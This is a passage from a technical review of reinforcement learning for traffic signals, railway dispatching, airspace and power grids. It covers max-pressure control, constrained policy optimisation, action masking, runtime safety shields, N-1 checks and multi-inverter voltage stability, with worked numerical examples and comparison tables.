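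The max-pressure rule uses no learning, forecasts or central computer. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1992 method for routing packets in radio networks, which traffic researchers adapted to junctions about twenty years later.

### What is proved about max-pressure

The main theorem is that max-pressure keeps the average queue length bounded across the whole network for every feasible demand, even though each junction uses only local measurements. Demand is feasible if some division of green time could serve it. For example, a north–south lane that receives 0.25 vehicles per second and can discharge 0.5 per second on green needs just over half the time. If the east–west lanes need just over 40 per cent, the total is just over 90 per cent and the demand is feasible. If both directions needed 60 per cent, the queues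 would grow under any controller.

The proof follows the sum of the squares of all the queues. Moving one vehicle from a queue of 14 to a queue of 9 changes this sum from 196 + 81 = 277 to 169 + 100 = 269. In general, a move from a queue of $x$ to a queue of $y$ lowers the sum by $2(x-y)-2$, so serving the largest differences lowers it fastest. If $X(t)$ is the list of all queues at time $t$, there are positive constants $k$ and $\varepsilon$ such that

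$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|X(t+1)|^2 - |X(t)|^2 \;\middle|\; X(t)\right] \le k - \varepsilon\,|X(t)|.$$

When the queues are long, the right-hand side is negative and the sum tends to fall. Averaging over a long period shows that the mean of $|X|$ is at most $k/\varepsilon$. As demand approaches capacity, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and the bound grows, so queues can still be long.

The original theorem also assumes that roads can hold any number of vehicles, that a vehicle leaving one queue joins the next immediately, that every turning movement has its own queue, and that the share of vehicles making each turn is constant. Real roads fill up, and a driver waiting for a jammed turning lane can block everyone behind. Early versions of the rule also did not account for the time lost at each change of phase. In the example that needs 90 per cent of the time, two changes per cycle at five seconds each would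 leave too little green unless the cycle lasted more than 100 seconds. A rule that may switch every 12 seconds could therefore fail to serve demand that a fixed timetable with long cycles can serve.

Later variants deal with several of these problems. Some require a larger advantage in pressure before switching from the current phase, and researchers have proved the stability result for such versions. Others give more weight to vehicles near the stop line. Al Asif and colleagues compared six variants on a simulated grid of 64 junctions, with decisions every 6 to 24 seconds, and found that the best interval differed substantially between variants. Anyone who uses max-pressure as a baseline for a learned controller therefore has to tune it too.

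### How learned signals coordinate

PressLight, published in 2019, used pressure as the reward. Its agents learn to keep the difference between incoming and outgoing traffic small over time, whereas max-pressure optimizes only the next step. At the single junction simulated in *LightSim* (2026), a pressure reward gave a queue score about a third better than a direct reward for short queues. A reward for throughput gave the worst queues.

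Agents at different junctions can also share parameters, so that they all use one neural network and each agent inputs its own observation. Nine junctions then produce nine times as much experience for that network, and the operator can add a junction without training a new network. Because junctions differ in shape, MPLight (2020) uses a network that scores each phase from the traffic on its movements, so the same calculation works with different sets of phases. Its observations include pressure.

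Adding the neighbours' measurements to an agent's observation tells it what is on the way, but some neighbours matter more than others, and which ones matter changes during the day. CoLight, from 2019, learns this with graph attention. For junction $i$, the network gives each neighbour $j$ a relevance score $e_{ij}$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})}.$$

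The agent then receives the weighted sum of its neighbours' descriptions. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the sum mostly reflects the first neighbour, perhaps the one upstream in the morning peak. A CoLight agent depends on working communication during operation, unlike an agent that needs only its own detectors.

*Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) reports that CoLight-based methods do very well on large simulated networks in Manhattan but converge unreliably on smaller ones, while MPLight-based methods converge well on both.

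### Learned signals against conventional ones

Learned agents perform well compared with the controllers that most cities have. Kwesiga and colleagues simulated a real corridor of seven junctions and compared their agents with the coordinated plans that the road authority had installed there. The agents used a central critic in training and only local observations afterwards. They cut travel time by 2 per cent in the main direction and 24 per cent in the other, and side streets also benefited. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports an average simulated delay of 27 seconds per vehicle with a learned controller, compared with 42 with detector-based control and 51 with a fixed timetable.

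Such results depend on traffic demand. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that many studies train and test on the same or nearly the same demand. Kwesiga and colleagues varied the demand, but only from 10 per cent below the measured volume to 5 per cent above it.

The advantage is much less clear against max-pressure. The 2025 work on generalized phase pressure includes an improved pressure rule without learning, which came close to some learned methods or beat them in simulations of Jinan and Hangzhou. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, provide a harder test, with blocked lanes on an artificial grid and on a network of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt. IDQN and IPPO train each junction's agent independently, while FMA2C and CoSLight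 add ways to coordinate. Travel times are in seconds and include any wait to enter the network:

| Controller | Grid, average | Grid, worst scenario | Ingolstadt, average | Ingolstadt, trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 303.9 | 348.9 | 332.8 | 3,808 |
| Max-pressure | 188.2 | 282.1 | 309.5 | 3,753 |
| IDQN | 249.8 | 572.5 | 307.9 | 3,802 |
| IPPO | 199.2 | 341.2 | 322.7 | 3,799 |
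| MPLight | 176.6 | 233.4 | 339.5 | 3,701 |
| FMA2C | 228.2 | 276.5 | 313.4 | 3,856 |
| CoSLight | 206.5 | 265.4 | 477.1 | 3,432 |
| Learned traffic model with planning | 154.1 | 207.8 | 232.8 | 3,958 |

No learned agent clearly beats max-pressure on both networks. MPLight beats it on the grid but is slower than the fixed timetable in Ingolstadt. IDQN is faster than max-pressure in three of the five grid scenarios but takes twice as long in the worst one, though it had trained without incidents. In Ingolstadt, IDQN is only 1.6 seconds faster, too small a difference to rank the two, but max-pressure leaves 193 vehicles per run waiting outside the network, compared with 20 for IDQN. These results use one trained model per learned method, so another training run might change the order.

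Better measurements helped more than any of the five learned policies. Many approaches in Ingolstadt have short turning lanes, and the detectors missed vehicles queuing behind them. When Nguyen and colleagues gave max-pressure a count of those vehicles, its average travel time fell from 309.5 to 268.2 seconds. (The learned agents did not receive the count, so they might have improved too.)

The controller in the last row uses learning differently. A neural network predicts how traffic will respond to each possible sequence of phases, and a search program uses the predictions to plan for all junctions together. Replacing the learned model with a conventional traffic model raised travel time in Ingolstadt by 31 to 34 per cent. The drawback is that planning requires central computation, which took 6.5 seconds on average for a decision due every 10 seconds. The simulation also assumed that each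 plan was ready instantly.

Learning can instead adjust the max-pressure rule. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) combines two versions of the rule, one based on queues and the other on the travel times of connected vehicles. A learned policy sets the weight of each version separately for every junction and time step, and the phase with the highest combined pressure gets green. Zhu and Tan prove that queues stay bounded for every demand strictly within capacity, whatever weights the policy chooses, as long as the policy uses only past information and no phase stays red beyond a set maximum. A badly trained policy may still cause delay. The proof also allows for roads of limited length, although vehicles that don't fit must wait outside the network.

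On a simulated network of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, the learned mixture cut average delay by 15.6 per cent compared with the queue version and 8.6 per cent compared with the travel-time version. It beat the best fixed mixture by about 7 per cent, which is the fairest measure of what learning added. That gain is modest, but the learned mixture has a guarantee that ordinary learned signal agents lack.

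### Trains and deadlock

Trains cannot steer around each other, so a dispatching mistake can cause not only delays but also a deadlock, in which each train is waiting for track that another occupies and none can move.

Suppose a single track connects stations A and B, with a passing loop halfway that holds two trains. Trains 1 and 2 are travelling from A to B, and train 3 is waiting at B to travel to A. Trains 1 and 2 enter the loop. The track between the loop and B is empty, so the dispatcher lets train 3 leave B. Train 3 now needs a place in the full loop, while trains 1 and 2 need the track that train 3 occupies, so one side has to reverse.

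Each of these moves met the interlocking's safety condition, because each train entered an empty section of track. An agent that observed only the next section would have made the same mistake. To avoid it, an agent needs to know how many trains are in the loop and which way they are heading. It also has to learn that holding train 3 at B causes a delay of a few minutes now but avoids a much longer one later.

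Mussi and colleagues describe rescheduling trains in real time as NP-hard in their 2024 position paper, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the network grows. Researchers study a simplified version in Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move between the cells of a grid and sometimes break down. Each train usually has its own agent, which chooses whether to stop, continue or take a branch. With five commands per train, ten trains have about 9.8 million possible joint actions at each step.

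Flatland has also been used for a series of competitions, and planning and search methods beat learned agents in the early rounds. The program that won in 2020 planned routes one train at a time, reserving each piece of track for the times when a train would use it and fitting later trains around those reservations. Planning trains in a bad order can leave later ones with poor routes, so the program repeatedly removed a group of trains from the timetable and replanned them, keeping the new plan if it was better.

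The planner also handled breakdowns simply, by keeping the planned order in which trains used each piece of track and making the others wait if one was late. In the example with the loop, a plan might send trains 1 and 2 over the eastern section before train 3. If train 2 breaks down in the loop, train 3 stays at B until train 2 has passed. This can delay every train, but it cannot cause a deadlock, because the original plan had none and the order is unchanged.

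The best learned entries finished well behind, but Mussi and colleagues credit the competitions with showing that learned behaviour can generalise and scale on simple dispatching tasks. They also cite work in which communication between agents improved the results. The speed of a learned policy would also be useful if a planner could not finish in time after a large disruption, though less so if the planner could keep the old order while it searched for a better one.

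Later hybrid methods from the wider field of multi-agent path planning keep the planner and use learning for only part of its work, such as choosing the order in which to plan the agents' routes or which group of agents to replan next. A poor choice then makes planning slower or the routes worse, but the planner still checks that the routes are compatible. For a railway, this seems a better use of learning than having each train's agent learn to avoid deadlocks by trial and error. A fair test compares such a method with the same planner using a simple rule for the order, since the planner may account for most of the result.

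### Aircraft and airspace

Air traffic controllers commonly keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than both limits. In the usual multi-agent design, each aircraft has an agent that observes the positions and courses of nearby aircraft and chooses a change of heading, speed or altitude. The reward penalises loss of separation and detours.

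Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude and speed are on courses that cross at right angles. One is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and the other is 44. They will pass about 2.8 miles apart (4 divided by the square root of 2). A detour that adds 3.1 miles to the second aircraft's route would raise the gap to five miles. But if both agents choose the same detour, the gap stays at 2.8 miles. The agents therefore need a rule for which aircraft gives way, or training that reliably produces one.

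Dividing airspace may not need distributed agents, because one decision covers a whole region. Splitting a sector, horizontally or vertically, reduces the number of aircraft each controller handles, but it requires another controller, and the two must hand over any aircraft that cross the new border. For example, if a sector with 18 aircraft is split evenly and three of them will cross the border, each controller starts with nine aircraft and the two must coordinate three handovers. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors now make this decision using information scattered across several platforms, with no integrated system to support them. The AI4REALNET project plans an assistant that recommends a division or, at higher levels of automation, carries it out.

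### What interlocking and conflict monitors block

Road junctions have a protective device comparable to railway interlocking, called a conflict monitor. It is separate from the program that chooses phases, and it checks the electrical supply to the lamps. If two conflicting movements receive green together, it takes over and sets the signals to flashing. Researchers can put similar protection into training. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator they built of the German town of Lemgo, in which a separate signal logic unit enforces the regulatory and safety requirements on the agent.

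A poor signal or railway dispatching policy therefore causes delay first, provided that its commands pass through these devices and cannot change their settings. But delay can become dangerous. A bad policy or falsified sensor data can keep a side street red for ten minutes without triggering the conflict monitor, and people who have waited that long may cross on red. Plain max-pressure can do this too, since a phase with one waiting car may never have the highest pressure. The monitor also does not react when a queue reaches back over a level crossing or onto a motorway, or traps an ambulance. On the railway, a bad order of trains can leave passengers stuck in a tunnel or crowd a platform. Clearing a deadlock may require staff to authorise unusual movements by hand, with less protection from the interlocking than in normal operation.

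Other kinds of traffic control have weaker barriers. Where agents set variable speed limits, as on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, the result depends on how drivers respond to the signs. In aviation, no fixed logic checks a controller's instructions to aircraft the way interlocking checks a dispatcher's commands to railway signals. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, but it warns the pilots only when another aircraft is already dangerously close. A conflict-resolution agent that gave instructions directly could therefore bring aircraft dangerously close to each other, and the remaining protection would be that warning, or a controller or pilot who noticed in time.

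## Keeping each action within operating limits

Suppose a policy saves €5,000 a day by running the lines a little closer to their limits, but overloads a line on one day in 1,000. If the designer has set a penalty of €4 million for an overload, the expected penalty is €4,000 a day. The policy still comes out €1,000 a day ahead, so training selects it. The training has worked correctly, because the riskier policy scores better whenever its saving exceeds the expected penalty.

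A penalty above 5,000 would reverse the choice, but only if the estimate of one day in 1,000 is right. Designers therefore tend to find the penalty by trial and error, and the usable range can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot spent a great deal of time outside that region, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

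### Limiting the expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. At each step the agent receives a reward $R$ and also a cost $C$, which might be 1 if any line is overloaded and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a budget $d$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ among those that satisfy

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} C(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

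The usual way to solve this is to combine reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty, but the algorithm adjusts it. After each round of training,

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

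Suppose the budget in the opening example is one overload in 5,000 days, so $d = 0.0002$ per day (ignoring discounting), and training starts with $\lambda = 4{,}000$ and $\eta = 1{,}000{,}000$. The risky policy causes an expected 0.001 overloads a day, which is 0.0008 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises to 4,800 and then to 5,600. The expected penalty is now 5.6 against a saving of 5, so training switches to the cautious policy. That policy causes no overloads, so $\lambda$ falls by 200 per round until it drops below 5,000 and the risky policy returns. If the updates settle, $\lambda$ ends at 5,000 with a policy that takes the risk on one day in five. This policy causes an expected 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 overloads a day, which equals the budget.

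This is the correct solution to the problem as the designer posed it, but few operators would call the constraint an operating limit, because it holds only on average over many days and doesn't prevent an overload on any given day. A budget of zero would be stricter. Since costs can't be negative, a policy with an expected cost of exactly zero would never overload a line. But the algorithm has to estimate the cost from samples. If each round covers 1,000 simulated days, the risky policy has a 37 per cent chance of completing a round without an overload, in which case its estimated cost is zero.

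The Lagrangian method also allows violations during training, while $\lambda$ is still moving. Constrained policy optimisation, the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. At each update it considers only policies near the current one, where "near" means that the average change in the action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most $\delta$. Among these it picks the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget, and it computes the multiplier afresh each time. If no nearby policy meets the budget, it takes a step that only lowers the cost. For the exact version of this update, Achiam and colleagues prove that

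$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step. The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term is about 140, yet a policy that was unsafe at every single step would accumulate a cost of only 100.

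The experiments went better than the bound suggests. On all the simulated robots, the cost moved almost directly to the limit and stayed near it, while with the Lagrangian method it often overshot or undershot on the way. Achiam and colleagues also got closer to the true limit by adding a safety factor, a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. All these results are still about average cost per episode.

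### Training several agents under a limit

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to teams of agents. The agents update one after another in random order, and each takes into account the changes that earlier agents have made. If all the changes are small enough, the team's expected reward never falls and every agent's expected cost stays within its limit. The proof needs exact costs and a measure of policy change at every state. The practical algorithm, MACPO, estimates both from samples, so it can produce a policy that exceeds a cost limit and must then bring the cost back down.

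Gu and colleagues also offer a simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which gives each agent its own multipliers. On simulated robots with different agents controlling different limbs, both algorithms soon brought the costs close to zero. Neither ensures that the limit holds at every step. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) say in *SafeDiSTL* that the practical version of MACPO does not guarantee them on every run either.

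In Gu and colleagues' model, an agent's cost depends on the state and on that agent's own action. This works for a limit that clearly belongs to one agent, but less well for a shared power line, which two agents can overload together even if neither would alone.

Zheng and colleagues work on such shared limits. Their method uses the simulator's equations to calculate how strongly each agent's action affected the worst violation in an episode, and divides the cost in proportion. It adds cost only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far, so the total equals the episode's peak violation. In one of their tests, six outer regions of a simulated city meter the traffic entering a shared core. If the core holds more than about 8,786 vehicles, congestion cuts the flow through it to less than one vehicle per second. The figures below are percentages of the results for agents trained with no limit:

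| Training method | Completed trips | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 100 |
| MACPO | 47.6 | 0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5 | 0.9 |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| SafeDiSTL with the cost split equally | 78.6 | 0.5 |
| The same, with another update rule for the multiplier | 100.2 | 100 |

The two older methods kept the core clear mostly by holding traffic outside, which lost more than half the trips. SafeDiSTL did much better, but apparently not because of how it divides the cost, since an equal split gave even more trips. The division clearly helped in another test, where three agents push a package around obstacles. The last row is the most troubling for an operator. When Zheng and colleagues changed only the rule for adjusting the multiplier, from fixed steps to Adam, a standard optimiser, the agents exceeded the limit for as long as agents trained with no limit.

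Constrained training therefore helps produce a policy that seldom proposes unsafe actions, but an operator who needs the limit to hold at a particular moment has to check the action at that moment.

### Masking, projection and barrier functions

Action masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A policy network usually gives each action a probability. The mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If three switching actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the mask forbids the first, the agent chooses between the other two with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

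Some masks stay the same in every state, such as the filter of de Mol and colleagues, which requires two lines on every busbar in use. A designer needs only the grid's wiring to apply it. A mask that enforces line loading has to predict the effect of every action in the current state. On the grid of 36 substations, simulating all the actions would take about two hours for each decision. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark tests, reports that researchers have used masking mainly in games and simple grid worlds with discrete actions.

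Projection suits continuous actions. The agent proposes an action $\tilde a$, and a program replaces it with the nearest action in the safe set:

$$a = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a' - \tilde a \rVert^2.$$

In the earlier inverter example, the voltage is $1.02 + 0.06P + 0.04Q$ and $P = 0.9$. Suppose the agent proposes to absorb reactive power of 0.4, so $Q = -0.4$. The voltage would be 1.058, above the limit of 1.05. The nearest safe action is to absorb 0.6, which brings the voltage to exactly 1.05.

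A correction that lands exactly on the limit leaves no margin for error. If the feeder's resistance is 0.063 rather than 0.06, the same correction gives 1.053, which exceeds the limit. The survey suggests projecting to a point some margin inside the safe set. In its benchmarks, both projection and masking did worse than replacement, which discards an unsafe proposal and substitutes a different safe action.

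Projection also requires a formula for the safe set that a program can search quickly. Voltage control on a feeder roughly meets this requirement, but substation switching does not. The distance between two substation configurations is the number of breakers that differ, and one breaker can matter more than five others.

Published results for voltage control are favourable. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), agents with a layer that corrects unsafe voltages earned higher rewards than agents trained with a voltage penalty, partly because the corrected agents had few penalties subtracted from their rewards. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) combines an adaptive multiplier with human-guided corrections during training, so the policy learns from the corrected actions. It reports better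 voltage security than its benchmarks, with low power losses, in simulated networks.

A control barrier function is a way to slow the network down as it nears a limit. The designer defines a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states, and permits only actions for which

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

For the city core, $h$ can be the limit minus the number of vehicles. If there is room for 1,000 more vehicles and $\alpha = 0.1$, the core may gain at most 100 in the next step, then 90, then 81, and it never passes the limit. The controllers can always meet this condition by closing the entrances.

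Some safety margins can still be positive when no action can keep them positive. A train travelling at 40 metres per second that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs 1,000 metres to stop. If it is 900 metres behind a stationary train, the distance between them is positive, but a collision is unavoidable. A valid barrier function would be the distance minus the braking distance, which is already −100 metres. Finding such a function requires a model of how the system moves and a bound on disturbances, and Gu and colleagues point out that these methods depend on specific assumptions about the state space and dynamics. Transmission grids are harder to handle because a line trip changes the flows at once. A condition that limits gradual change would have to apply to both the present loadings and those after each possible trip.

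### Simulation before execution, and the fallback controller

For switching actions, the practical method is to simulate each one before taking it and reject it if the simulation shows a violation. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* reports that many learned grid controllers already do this, and treats the need for online simulation as a problem. The simulator needs the same data as an operator's contingency analysis: the grid's wiring, line impedances and ratings, present measurements, and a forecast for the next few minutes.

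When an action is rejected, a fallback controller must choose another. A signal controller can return to its fixed timetable, an inverter can return to its droop curve, and a train can brake. On a transmission grid, the usual fallback is to do nothing, which is fine in normal conditions but does not relieve an overloaded line.

The fallback also has to work safely in whatever state the learned agent leaves the network, so the check has to cover more than the action's immediate effect. Suppose a battery must supply 10 megawatts for two hours in the evening to keep a line within its limit. A learned agent sells the battery's energy in the afternoon, and every step passes the check because no line is overloaded. By evening the battery is empty, and the fallback controller has no stored energy to use. A better check would block any sale that leaves less than 20 megawatt-hours in the battery before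 the peak. In general, the check should allow an action only if the fallback could keep the network within limits from every state the action might lead to. This requires a forecast and a fallback simple enough for engineers to analyse.

A runtime check, or shield, can replace an agent's unsafe action with a safe one during training. If designers then train the agent on data that pair the good result with the unsafe proposal, the agent learns to propose that action again. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) avoids this by penalizing the agent every time the shield changes its proposal.

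### When several agents act at once

In the earlier example, two substations can each relieve an overloaded line by switching, but they overload another line if both switch. Each agent simulates its own action, assumes that its neighbour will not switch, and finds the action safe, so both switch and overload the other line. Gu and colleagues give a similar example of two cars that cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other.

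One remedy is to give each agent a list of permitted actions such that every combination is safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that builds these lists from a central shield. It starts with a joint action known to be safe and adds an action to an agent's list only if all the resulting combinations are safe. For the two substations, it would start with both agents holding and might then allow the first to switch. It could not then allow the second to switch as well, because switching both is unsafe. The lists can therefore cover only two of the three safe joint actions, and the second agent has to hold even when the first is out of service.

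A central check avoids this loss. Checking a joint action takes only one simulation, however many agents are involved. If the check rejects the action, the program has the harder task of finding a safe alternative among all the combinations of the agents' actions. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites an earlier result in which a central shield failed with only two agents.

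*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* instead divides the state space among several shields, each of which checks the agents in its part. An agent needs approval from both shields to move from one part to another, and otherwise stays where it is. The 2023 work on dynamic shielding found that agents get stuck at the borders because neither shield has enough information to approve safe moves. It therefore merges the shields of agents that come close to each other. But these merged shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, and *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that this doesn't guarantee lasting safety.

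Agents can also decide in a fixed order, so that each one checks its action against the choices already made. This needs communication at every step, and the earlier agents may leave the last one no slack within the operating limits.

Transmission grids can use a simpler method, allowing only one switching action at a time. The coordinator of de Mol and colleagues picks a single proposal, so one simulation covers everything the agents are about to do. The grid then responds more slowly when a large disturbance requires several actions. Inverters adjust continuously and can't be limited to acting one at a time, so they need fixed shares of the available voltage margin or a joint check. Even with a joint check of every action, the inverters can still make the voltage oscillate within its allowed band, which is a stability problem.

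### A runtime check on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a simulation-based shield in Grid2Op. The shield simulates each action proposed by a learned policy one step ahead. If any line's predicted loading exceeds a threshold (1.0 in the main text, 0.98 in the implementation notes), the shield vetoes the action and no action is taken in that step. According to the implementation notes, the policy can only disconnect a single line or do nothing.

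There are four variants: a "flat" policy that acts directly, a shield without the hierarchy, a hierarchy without the shield, and the complete system. In the hierarchy, a high-level policy proposes changes to the topology and a lower level carries them out. Malik trained all the policies on the grid of 14 substations. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, or less than 17 hours. The loadings below are the highest in each episode, averaged over episodes:

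| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Highest loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | not given |
| | Flat policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
| Forced line outage | Flat policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
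| Large grid, no retraining | Flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield helps the flat policy survive three times as long after an outage. But Malik makes the stronger claim that the shield guarantees feasibility, and he describes safety as a "runtime invariant" that holds regardless of the policy's quality.

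The table contradicts the claim that safety does not depend on the policy. Random actions behind the shield lasted 102 of 200 steps on average, well short of the unshielded policy. This is probably because an agent that can only disconnect lines keeps removing capacity. Each disconnection passes the check because the remaining lines can carry the present load, but when demand rises some steps later, doing nothing no longer helps.

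After a forced outage, the flat policy with the shield still reached an average peak loading of 1.14. The shield could not have prevented the first overload, because the outage was external, but its veto rule may have prolonged it. If a line is at 1.30 and the policy proposes an action that would lower it to 1.05, the shield vetoes the action because the predicted loading is still above the threshold, and the line stays at 1.30. Malik's main text describes a search for a corrective action close to the proposed one, which might avoid this problem, but the implementation notes mention only taking no action.

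The shield only stops the learned policy from carrying out a disconnection that the simulator predicts will overload a line at the next step.

The complete system performed well, but the results don't show whether the shield contributed anything. The system survived all 20 stress episodes, and the shield hardly acted, with five vetoes in total (0.25 per episode). Malik gives no stress result for the hierarchy alone to compare this with. On the large grid, all four variants survived, and the flat policy with no shield came within 0.01 of the complete system's peak loading, so that test was too easy or too short to separate them. Another variant replaces the shield with a "CBF" filter and has no vetoes in the stress test, but Malik doesn't define the barrier function, so it is unclear what the filter checks.

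The samples are also small, with 30 episodes for normal operation and 20 for the outages. Malik gives no number for the large grid, but his stated default is five. At 95 per cent confidence, surviving all 20 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent, and surviving all five is compatible with a rate of up to 45 per cent.

### What a one-step check misses

Suppose a proposed action would leave two parallel lines, each rated at 80 megawatts, carrying 60 and 40 megawatts. The highest loading is 60/80 = 0.75, well below the limit of 1, so a one-step check accepts the action. If either line then trips, the other must carry all 100 megawatts, a loading of 1.25. The check correctly finds that the next step is within limits, but it does not test whether the action meets the N-1 rule.

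To cover that rule, the check has to simulate the action again for each line that might fail. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes an agent that does this. A neural network trained by imitation ranks 2,000 switching actions. The agent simulates each of the top ten with all lines in service and again with each line out in turn, then picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. In the example, it would compare 1.25 with the worst cases of the other nine actions, and would prefer one that moved at least 20 megawatts to another route.

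An operator may accept a brief overload after a failure if a remedy would work in time, so a strict threshold of 1 on every simulated outage can reject actions that the rules allow. Simulating the remedy too would make the check more accurate, but it adds another round of simulations for every outage that causes an overload.

Computing time then limits how many outages the controller can check. Checking ten candidates against 59 single outages takes about a minute, as in the earlier calculation. Covering every pair of outages means 17,110 cases and takes 31 minutes, by which time the loads have changed, so the result is out of date. To save time, the program can use line outage distribution factors to screen all the cases approximately and then simulate only the doubtful ones. The controller also needs a deadline, after which it treats an unfinished check as a rejection.

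### Model error and states with no safe action

The check can miss an overload if its prediction is too low. Malik's equation for the grid includes a term for disturbances such as changes in load and wind, but the shield's prediction leaves it out. If the shield predicts a loading of 0.97 and the real flow is 4 per cent higher, the loading is 1.01, which is above the limit. An operator can measure these errors by comparing past predictions with later meter readings, then lower the threshold to allow for them. If nearly all the errors are below 0.05, a threshold of 0.95 covers them. On a line that can carry 400 megawatts, this gives up 20 megawatts of capacity.

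A margin doesn't help much if the model is wrong about which lines are connected. When a faulty signal shows an open breaker as closed, the simulator routes power along a path that doesn't exist, and its error can be as large as a line's entire flow. The check therefore also has to compare the model's present flows with the measured ones and hand over to the fallback controller if they disagree.

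Margins can also leave the controller with no permitted action. If the voltage limit in the inverter example is lowered from 1.05 to 1.047 to allow for model error, the inverter must absorb reactive power of 0.675. Its rating allows only 0.63, so projection has no solution. Also letting the controller cut active power can solve this. If the inverter reduces its active power from 0.9 to 0.85, it needs to absorb only 0.6, which its rating allows.

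When all ten candidate actions would cause an overload after some outage, the agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* ignores outages and picks the action with the lowest loading while all lines are in service. It also leaves one line out of its outage list, because losing that line starts a cascade within three steps whatever the agent does. Both choices are reasonable for a program that has to act, but in both cases the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule, so the control room operator needs to know.

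A check that only accepts or rejects can't handle these states, because it treats a loading of 1.05 the same as one of 1.30. The check needs to rank the available actions in an order that engineers have agreed beforehand. For example, it might first accept an overload that the line can carry for ten minutes, then pay for redispatch, and cut load only if neither would work in time.

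## Checking that many local controllers are stable together

Two inverters that each correct their own voltage well can make it oscillate when they run together. Suppose they share a line with a reactance of 0.1, which then divides into a branch of 0.1 to the first inverter and a branch of 0.2 to the second. When an inverter changes its reactive power, the voltage at its own connection changes in proportion to the reactance of its whole path to the substation. The voltage at the other connection changes in proportion to the shared part. A matrix collects these effects:

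$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At every step each inverter measures its voltage error, the difference between the voltage and its reference value, and lowers the reactive power it supplies by $k$ times that error. Engineers call $k$ the gain. The two errors, written together as $e$, then follow

$$e_{t+1} = (I - kX)\,e_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Take $k = 6$. If only the first inverter runs, each step multiplies its error by 1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.2, so the voltage overshoots slightly and settles. The second inverter alone has a factor of 1 − 6 × 0.3 = −0.8, so its voltage swings for longer but also settles. With both running, the errors grow:

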